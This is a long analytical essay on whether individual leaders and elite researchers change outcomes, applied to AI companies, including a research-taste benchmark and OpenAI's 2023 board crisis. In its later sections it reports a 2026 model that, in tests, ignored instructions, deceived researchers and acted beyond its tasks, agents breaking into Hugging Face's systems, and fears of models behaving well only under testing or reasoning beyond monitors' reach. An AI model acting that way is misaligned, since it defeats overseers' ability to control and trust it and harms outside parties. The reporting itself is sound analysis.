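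Education is a rough proxy for ability. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) uses data on more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004 and examines departures through natural death or terminal illness. According to a 2011 blog post of the same title that quotes the paper's main figures, growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate qualification, but by only 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one. The successors of highly educated leaders tend to be less educated, so the fall suggests that the departed leader's education, or the ability it reflects, had helped growth.

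The blogger admired the research but still advised against putting much faith in comparisons across countries. A postgraduate degree also reflects family money, foreign contacts and an early interest in policy, any of which might help a leader govern. In *What Good Is a College Degree?*, the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) found that national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors with college degrees generally performed about as well as those without. This doesn't flatly contradict Besley and colleagues, whose figures concern postgraduate education. But if ability explained the growth figures, a college degree should predict at least some difference in performance, and Carnes and Lupu found very little.

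Close elections allow a better comparison between places. *The impact of educated leaders on economic development* compares Indian constituencies where a graduate narrowly beat a non-graduate with those where the graduate narrowly lost. Such narrow results are nearly random, so the two groups of constituencies should be otherwise similar. Night-time lights, a stand-in for economic activity, grew about 3 percentage points faster where the graduate won, and those places also got better roads and electricity. The candidates may still differ in more than education, since a close vote doesn't even out their wealth or connections.

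The most direct evidence on ability comes from European monarchs, who inherited their thrones regardless of how well they could rule. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, and inbreeding tends to lower cognitive ability. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer used differences in how closely monarchs' parents were related as a natural experiment. Their data cover 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800, according to *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability raised the state's performance by 0.7 standard deviations.

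That is an enormous effect, but the measures may be unreliable. Ottinger and Voigtländer's ability scores come from historical records, and chroniclers may have called a king able because his kingdom prospered. Using the parents' kinship helps, because it was fixed before the reign began. But inbreeding damages health as well as intellect, and a king might govern badly because he was sickly, whatever his ability. The measure of state performance is also subjective.

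Ottinger and Voigtländer found that monarchs' ability affected how their states performed when the monarchs had largely unconstrained power, but had no effect once parliaments checked them. This is consistent with Jones and Olken's result for autocrats, although the two studies cover different centuries and use different methods.

### Shuffling leaders' terms

Deaths in office are rare, and the cause can be hard to discover for less prominent leaders. Berry and Fowler, political scientists at the University of Chicago, devised a test that uses every leader's term, however it ended.

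They first run a regression that in effect assigns each leader the average outcome during that leader's time in office. They record r², the share of the variation in outcomes that these averages account for. Then they shuffle the order in which the leaders of each country, city or company served, keeping the length of every term the same, and recalculate r². They repeat this many times (1,000 for world leaders) and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one. Luck and long-run trends improve the fit of shuffled orders as much as that of the real order, so if the real order fits unusually well, the leaders probably differed.

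The smallest possible example has two leaders and three years. Suppose a country's economy grows by 4 and 5 percent in Ana's two years in office, then by 1 percent in Ben's single year. Ana's average is 4.5 percent, half a point from each of her years, and the two leaders' averages account for 94 percent of the variation in growth. The only other order puts Ben in the first year and Ana in the second and third, with each year's growth unchanged. Ana's average is then 3 percent, two points from each of her years, and the leaders' averages account for 8 percent of the variation.

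One such country proves nothing, because the real order would fit better half the time even if Ana and Ben were equally good. The probability of it fitting better in all of ten similar countries by luck is about 1 in 1,000. The leaders must also serve terms of different lengths, because if Ana and Ben had each served two years out of four, swapping them would not change the fit.

A selection of Berry and Fowler's results shows why the shuffling is necessary:

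| Leaders and outcome | Fit of the real order | Average fit of shuffled orders | Shuffles that fit better than the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| – countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| – countries that changed system | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| – countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
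| US governors, income | 16.6% | 15.4% | 23.9% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| Chief executives, cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 3.0% |
| Professional basketball coaches, wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

Berry and Fowler found no effect of mayors on employment. Mayors appear to account for 61 percent of the variation in employment, but they account for just as much when they are assigned to the wrong years. Berry and Fowler also found no effect on crime or city payrolls, even in cities where the mayor has more independent authority.

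World leaders clearly differ in their effect on economic growth. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. Berry and Fowler also attribute about 24 percent of the variation in growth to leaders. In the simulations behind that figure, leader effects one-ninth the size of the yearly noise count as a tenth of the variation, so the figure compares standard deviations. As a share of variance, the more usual measure, it would be about 9 percent.

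Berry and Fowler found that governors affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but found little sign that they affected income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed these results. Governors seem to have real power over particular decisions but little over the wider economy.

Coaches matter in every major sport that Berry and Fowler examined, though part of the difference between coaches comes from the style of play they prefer. In college basketball, coaches had a larger effect on points scored and points allowed than on the margin between the two. Some coaches prefer a fast game, in which both teams score more. A study of points scored alone would show a large difference between coaches, which researchers could easily mistake for a difference in skill.

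Researchers disagree about whether leader effects vary less in democracies than in autocracies, though the disagreement may be smaller than it first seems. Berry and Fowler cite Easterly and Pennings as finding at least as much variation in democracies. The April 2020 version of *Leader Value Added* reports more underlying variation among autocrats. But growth in autocracies is also much noisier, which makes an individual autocrat's contribution harder to detect, so autocrats are no more common than democrats among the 45 or so leaders whose effects stand out.

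A lack of detectable differences can also mean that democracies consistently choose similar leaders. If every serious candidate for prime minister is competent, replacing one with another changes little, but replacing any of them with a random citizen might change a lot. In terms of the influence formula, the test can't distinguish a leader who has little room to act from one who has plenty of room but is highly replaceable.

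### Chief executives

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar began the modern argument about business leaders with *Managing with Style* (2003), which tracked executives who moved between large US companies. If an executive borrows heavily at one company and then at the next, the habit probably belongs to the person. They found such personal styles in investment, borrowing and acquisitions, and found that some executives were associated with higher profits than others.

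Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) replied in *Managers with and without Style* that boards choose when to change leaders and whom to hire. A board that wants to expand may pick an executive known for expansion, so the new policy is partly the board's idea. Fee and his colleagues therefore looked at departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths, and found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies changed more when the board may have forced the departure. An executive can still be important in such a case, because the board may need a particular kind of person to carry out its plan, but others had already decided to change direction.

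Berry and Fowler also criticize the statistic that Bertrand and Schoar used, an adjusted r² that accounts for the number of managers but not for trends. When Berry and Fowler assigned mayors to the wrong years, the mayors still appeared, by that measure, to explain more than half of the variation in employment.

Their own test covered nearly 600 large US companies between 1970 and 2015 and nine measures of policy and performance. Only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect of the chief executive. With nine independent tests, there would be a 37 percent chance of at least one such result even if chief executives made no difference. The sample was large enough to detect substantial effects, so the failure to find them is evidence against them. This finding is also consistent with the tiny differences in talent that Gabaix and Landier inferred from pay.

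In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish data on executives' hospital stays and concluded that chief executives have a significant effect on profit and investment. Companies did worse when the chief executive was in hospital, but the illness of other senior executives had no similar effect. The damage was greater in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on skilled staff.

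Both results can be true because the hospital study measures what a company loses when its leader is absent, while Berry and Fowler measure what it gains or loses by having one leader instead of another. The second comparison is the one that matters for ability. If every qualified chief executive added $10 million a year to a company's profit, compared with having nobody in charge, shuffling their terms would reveal no difference between them. But if one of them spent five weeks in hospital and nobody covered the work, the company could lose about $1 million. Most Danish firms are also far smaller than the ones Berry and Fowler studied and have fewer people who can stand in for the boss.

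### From growth and profit to advanced AI

Leaders have the clearest effects where little constrains them, and the heads of frontier AI companies face few formal checks from outside. Their companies are also fast-growing and depend on a few skilled people, like the businesses in which Danish chief executives mattered most. A null result for large US companies over 45 years may therefore underestimate what an AI executive can do, since many of those companies were mature businesses with settled procedures. Shuffling the order of chief executives can't test this directly at a company like Anthropic, which has had the same one since it was founded.

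Leaders can matter even in competitive fields, as sports coaches do, but coaches affect who wins. If every basketball team hired a better coach, each game would still have one winner and one loser. Similarly, an excellent executive could put a company ahead of its rivals without making the industry any safer, and this would appear as a large leader effect in a study of profits.

Officials may resemble governors, who influence budgets and crime more than their state's economy. Like budgets, export controls and testing requirements are things officials can influence more directly, whatever effect those measures have on the eventual danger from AI.

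The decisions that matter most for advanced AI may be ones that a leader makes once or twice and can't reverse, and annual averages are a poor way to study such decisions. In the invented case of Vera, waiting cut the risk of an accident from 12 to 2 percent, but detecting that difference reliably from accident records would take about 100 releases with the wait and 100 without. Similarly, Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too rare for their sample to reveal an effect.

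A single act can still outweigh the rest of a leader's record. The most negative contribution to growth that Easterly and Pennings could confirm was that of Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought on crippling foreign sanctions. That damage appeared while Cédras was in power, but Berry and Fowler's test assumes that leaders affect outcomes only during their own terms. It would therefore miss the harm if an executive's decision to weaken a safety programme caused an accident under a successor.

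Ottinger and Voigtländer's study of monarchs suggests that a ruler's ability can matter a great deal if the ruler has real power. But they measured how well states performed, and monarchs generally wanted strong states, so the able ones were getting more of what they wanted. An able leader of an AI company might also get more of what they want, which may not be safety.

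## Natural experiments and measurements on elite researchers

Economists have studied the unexpected deaths of leading scientists in much the same way as those of presidents and autocrats. The records are better for scientists, because papers list their authors and the earlier work they draw on. But a long list of papers is weak evidence of a scientist's influence, since other people might have published most of the same results a year later.

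### When a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts from a list of 10,349 eminent life scientists in the United States, about 5 percent of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. Each had written papers with about 47 other faculty members at US medical schools. The study matched those collaborators with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors were still alive. Before the deaths, the two groups had been publishing at about the same rate, so any gap that opened afterward was probably due to the deaths.

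The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. Across 47 collaborators, that loss equals about the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Collaborators lost more output if they worked on topics close to the star's or if the star was highly cited. Collaborators of the best-connected stars lost no more than others, which suggests that stars did not help mainly by steering grants towards their collaborators or introducing them to the right people. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

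Collaborators are most likely to suffer when a star scientist dies, so their losses may give a misleading picture of the whole field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also examines the rest of the field. Its title paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who thought new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. The study covers the deaths of 452 stars, some sudden and some expected, and compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had survived.

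After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death, so total output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5 percent. That rise could be chance, but a large decline is very unlikely.

The newcomers' work was unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter fell slightly. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central problems but drew on ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the star's research.

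The stars had rarely blocked outsiders by formal means. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, so they may have been reluctant to challenge someone so prominent.

A star can therefore have a large effect on which ideas a field pursues but little effect on how much work it produces. The effect on ideas isn't always good. A celebrated researcher whose approach to AI safety discouraged everyone else from trying another would be very influential, but the field might be better off without them.

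Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do nearly all the research. Frontier AI is similar. A biologist can move into a subfield after its star scientist dies with an ordinary laboratory and a new grant, but someone with a new way to train the largest models needs a company's computers. Outsiders may therefore take longer to replace a leading AI researcher, and executives have more say over who gets to try.

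### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this difference to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, with data from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same university made them less productive, even when those colleagues were excellent.

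His earlier working paper, *Peer effects in science* (2009), also examined co-authors and found that losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. This result deserves less weight because the abstract of the 2012 article omits it, but it fits the American evidence, in which a shared topic mattered more than a shared building.

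The dismissals still hurt the universities themselves. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared their effect with that of bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of their scientists lowered the universities' output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of their physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it later recovered. If the remaining scientists were as productive as before, the lasting damage probably came from losing the work of those who left and not replacing them with equally good scientists.

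The German evidence may be a poor guide to whether an AI company should protect its staff before its data centres, because an AI researcher may need thousands of chips, while a theoretical physicist in the 1930s needed few machines. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad, so Germany's loss was larger than the world's. Similarly, when a leading researcher moves from one AI company to another, the old employer may suffer for years while the field loses very little.

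### Whether someone else would have found it

If two people independently make the same discovery, the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't made it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 such cases in 1922. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases by 1961 and noticed that people had been independently identifying this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

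Merton thought that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of the argument, a discovery with one author is usually one that others would also have made if that author hadn't published first. Scientists act as though they believe this, since they worry so much about being first. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, takes a similar view and counts at least six people who discovered the periodic system over several years. In technology, Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions, which found that two or more teams made almost all of them independently at nearly the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental error.

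Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show how often people discover the same thing independently. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where scientists register each protein structure before publishing it, separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9 percent of cases. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected at most about 1 in 5,000 US patents.

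We can use these rates to estimate roughly how long a discovery would be delayed if its author had never worked on it. The table assumes that the chance of someone else finding it is the same every year. Clancy uses rates of 2 to 3 percent for an ordinary paper and 10 percent for an important one. The last row is hypothetical and represents a crowded race.

| Chance per year that someone else finds it | Still unfound after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
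|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

Merton's argument is strongest for discoveries whose importance is clear in advance. Many scientists pursue these. For example, the most popular group of related proteins attracts almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the main line of scientific progress is secure whoever works on it, but that many of its offshoots are not. The discoveries that depend most on particular researchers are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

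Individuals can shape a field's direction for decades. During the Cold War, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted prodigies such as Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did much less work in the areas where it excelled. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas had no clear, dramatic effect on the quality of American mathematics.

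The same AI researcher is much harder to replace when the deadline is short. Suppose a researcher invents a test for a dangerous flaw, and other teams would have had a 50 percent chance of inventing it in any given year. If a company needs the test within two years, the chance that another team would have invented it in time is 75 percent. If the company needs it within six months, the chance is only 29 percent.

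Leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that most capability discoveries would soon have come from someone else. However, the companies may also stay close because they copy one another and hire one another's staff. A safety problem that only a handful of people are working on may be more like a Cold War branch of mathematics. An elite researcher could then have more lasting influence by moving to a neglected safety problem than by making a larger advance that three rivals are also pursuing.

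### Claims of hundredfold productivity

A much bolder claim is that exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If they added hundreds of times more to the world, they would be very hard to replace.

It is easy to find a ratio that large by counting papers, but the ratio is much smaller when scientists are compared with their peers. Alfred Lotka reported in 1926 that the number of authors with a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 10,000 authors with one paper, about 100 have written ten and one has written a hundred. A scientist with 300 papers has therefore published hundreds of times as much as the most common kind of author, who publishes only once. But many of those single-paper authors were students who left science, so they are a poor comparison for a professor with a forty-year career. Among the 452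 stars in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the average was 138 papers and the most prolific had 1,380, or ten times as many.

Counting papers also credits heads of laboratories with other people's work. In the life sciences, the junior scientist who did the research is usually listed first and the head of the laboratory last, but the paper adds one to each person's total.

Replaceability shrinks the ratio further. Suppose a star writes 100 papers on problems that everyone knows are important, and a peer writes one on an obscure question. If others had a 10 percent chance each year of making each of the star's discoveries, then without the star about 12 of the 100 would still be missing after twenty years. If the peer's discovery had a 2.5 percent chance each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of still being missing without the peer. The star wrote 100 times as many papers but made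 only about 20 times as much difference to what the world knows after twenty years. That is still a big gap, and the calculation leaves out the value of having the other 88 discoveries sooner and the greater importance of the star's subjects.

Even a perfect count of past discoveries wouldn't show how much an excellent researcher improves the chance of solving a particular problem in time. A more direct approach is to give several researchers the same problem and resources and see how far each gets.

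### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure one part of research taste (skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results) separately from coding skill. It tested 24 human experts and 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

They created eight problems in AI research and kept the details secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. They published a similar problem as an example. In it, the researcher has to choose the best text for training a small language model from a large, messy collection in nine languages. The collection has more than 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu, but each language counts equally towards the score.

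The human or AI researcher describes an experiment in words. A separate AI system, the same one for every researcher, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, and continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single advanced chip or five days have passed. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI advice, and the best of their attempts became the standard for the models.

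A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model matched the expert's final result after 20, the model scores 2. If the model finished behind the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn used the time the expert took to reach the model's final result. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07 because the expert matched its 40-hour result in about three hours, or 7 percent of the time.

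The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because scores varied enormously between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, mostly because of the experts' salaries. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

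The quality of the models' final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of recent acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress on these problems slows as the easy improvements run out. A model that ends up slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's best result many hours earlier. TasteVal's main score therefore rises quickly once models reach human level, even if their finished work is only moderately better.

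The problems are also easier to work on than real research. Researchers get an accurate score, usually in under ten minutes, and run one experiment at a time on one chip, whereas frontier AI companies run many at once on far larger systems, often without a reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores.

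The strongest human attempts had one clear advantage, which was that the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so this result doesn't show a lasting human advantage. About 72 percent of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, 20 percent followed a known recipe and 8 percent substantially changed a known method. Either 40 hours on one chip is too little to invent something new, or these problems don't require it.

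### Choosing the problem

Human skill at designing experiments is probably losing value quickly. Even an elite researcher twice as good at it as the best expert in TasteVal would roughly match a model that costs a few hundred dollars. This makes a walkout by such researchers less of a threat to their company.

Skill at choosing research problems may become more valuable for a while. Suppose two research directors can each run 20 projects a year. Nadia picks a worthwhile problem 30 percent of the time and Omar 20 percent, so she gets six useful results and he gets four. If better AI halves the computing time each project needs, both can run 40 projects, so she gets 12 useful results and he gets eight. Nadia's advantage has doubled from two results to four, although neither director has become better at choosing problems. If an AI system learns to pick problems as well as Nadia, her advantage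 disappears.

TasteVal can't show how soon that might happen, because everyone received the problem in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that if skill at choosing problems were improving as fast as skill at designing experiments, their results would move the median date for superintelligence in an AI Futures Project model from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call such calculations naive extrapolations and say that progress would be slower if skill at choosing problems improves more slowly.

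Models might get better at choosing research problems more slowly, because feedback on a choice can take years to arrive, while TasteVal's models learned within minutes whether an experiment had worked. Models' ability to predict the results of experiments, another part of research judgement, is already improving more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested it, the best model had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, models won't close 90 percent of the gap until about October 2030.

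People may also keep this job because they have the authority to do it, whatever their ability. Deciding how much computing power should go to safety research is partly a scientific judgement about what would work and partly a choice about how much risk to accept. If AI agents can carry out almost any project a company funds, the executive who chooses the projects does much of what a chief scientist used to do, and may do it badly without a scientist's knowledge.

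Faster research would also make individual researchers easier to replace. In the safety test example, other teams had a 29 percent chance of inventing the test within six months. If AI agents let them work ten times as fast, they could do five years of work at their present pace in that time, and the chance would rise to 97 percent. The inventor would then hardly matter, provided that somebody had decided to fund the other teams.

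The people who make such decisions won't necessarily get any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what could happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but the paper argues that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. Among other measures, it recommends making it more likely that the politicians and company heads with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable.

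## What the record of AI companies shows

A company head's accountability depends on who can overrule them, and people at frontier AI companies have fought over this in public several times since 2023. For each case, it helps to ask who could have decided otherwise, whether a replacement would have done the same, and whether the decision lasted. Greenstein's tests cover only the first two questions, room to act and replaceability. The third also matters because others can undo a decision even when the people who made it had full authority, as happened to OpenAI's directors within a week.

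### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, and kept the non-profit's board in control so that the mission would come before profits. On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

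Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four board members who removed Altman, told him on a video call that he was fired. Four days later the board agreed to take him back. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine, retells the story from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff.

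Any of the four directors could have prevented Altman's dismissal by voting no, because three votes out of six are not a majority. On paper, each had about as much power over the decision as a single director can have. But three of the four soon lost their seats, and Altman still runs the company.

The obvious explanation for Altman's return to OpenAI is that the staff forced the board to back down. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, and an AI company can do little without its researchers. The episode is probably the best evidence for Brookings' argument that technical staff are powerful when they act together.

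Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave much easier to carry out, though. It was OpenAI's largest investor but had no vote on the board. After the dismissal it offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group, and the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs too. People who left could therefore expect to keep the same colleagues, the same boss and plenty of computing power, instead of scattering among rival companies. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

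Altman's own standing also mattered. Within three days, the board appointed two interim chief executives, first Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Neither could calm the staff. If employees had only wanted competent management, they could have demanded new directors and accepted another chief executive.

Some of Altman's standing came from his talent for raising money. According to 中国企业家杂志, he began courting Microsoft's chief executive in 2018, and several Microsoft executives agreed to an initial investment, but Bill Gates had doubts. OpenAI had shown AI that played video games and a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Gates wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific ideas and answer questions about them. OpenAI's closest thing to that was its language model GPT-2, so its researchers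 decided to train a larger model on more data to persuade him. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

If that account is right, a fundraiser and a sceptical investor helped decide what OpenAI's scientists worked on. But the scientists might well have built a bigger language model anyway, in which case the deal affected the timing of their work more than its direction.

More evidence about 2023 came out when Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, sued the company over its move away from its non-profit origins. In sworn testimony reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she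 answered "no". The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Murati's testimony does make the staff letter look different. She had complained to the board about how Altman managed the company, and yet she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too. So a signature didn't necessarily mean trust in Altman. It could mean that the signer thought OpenAI would collapse without him, or simply expected everyone else to leave. Once most of your colleagues seem certain to go, there is little reason to stay, whatever you think of the boss. (Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason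 for some caution about her account.)

Altman probably returned because the staff had enough power to reverse his firing and he was the one candidate whom both staff and investors already wanted. Much of the staff's power depended on Microsoft's offer. An equally able chief executive with weaker ties to either group might not have returned.

A more skilful OpenAI board might have succeeded in removing Altman. The directors gave Microsoft only minutes of warning and never gave the staff a detailed explanation. Directors who better judged how people would react could have won over Murati and Microsoft first, or decided that they couldn't remove Altman and supervised him more closely instead. It is less clear how much his removal would have changed for the rest of the world. If the board had held firm and the staff had left, most of OpenAI's research would probably have continued inside Microsoft,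 where no non-profit board would have had any say over it.

### A shelved model and three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's staff had a smaller but perhaps more useful success in September 2026. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety* (Ray, 2026). The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

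The earlier worked example halved a researcher's influence because the company was only 50 percent likely to use a new safety test. In this case the company used the tests, and they changed what it released to the public. The people who designed and ran the tests therefore had real influence over the release, even though executives had the final say.

But a chief executive with no particular interest in safety might have shelved the model too. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. Customers don't want an agent that opens their apps without permission. And after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, another incident would have been very embarrassing for the company. Because safety and commercial interest both favored shelving the model, it is hard to tell whether the safety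 staff were persuasive or just reported a problem with a product.

The decision held for that model, but the gap in the product line lasted only weeks. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter "AI #195". The tests served their purpose if engineers fixed the faults in that time, but they achieved much less if the newer model had merely learned to behave well during testing.

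Days after the cancellation, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

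The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a much more detailed account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the existing rules. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several AI companies, and the letter says he coordinated with board members and removed sensitive details from anything he shared. Wang could read an executive's email because she had once needed it for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within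 minutes.

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Wang agrees that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen, and Korbak agrees that he talked to METR a lot. The accounts differ over whether this was misconduct, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what OpenAI found. The researchers' version is more specific, which makes it easier to check, but the researchers chose which details to include.

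The commitments Balesni was seeking help explain why contact with outsiders matters. Current models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and safety staff can read it to look for deception or dangerous plans. Korbak and colleagues warn that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, and Korbak had been investigating why it had got worse in OpenAI's Astra models. A company might build a more capable model by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. If the company refuses, a rival may do it and gain a lead. An agreement between companies would remove that temptation, but somebody has to talk to the other companies to arrange one.

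Safety staff therefore seem to have the most influence when they give executives a test result and the company already has a process for acting on it. They have less protection when their work takes them outside the company, where they would need to go to slow down other AI companies as well as their own. That would be true even if OpenAI was entirely justified in firing these three, because their former colleagues still have to guess what the company will allow.

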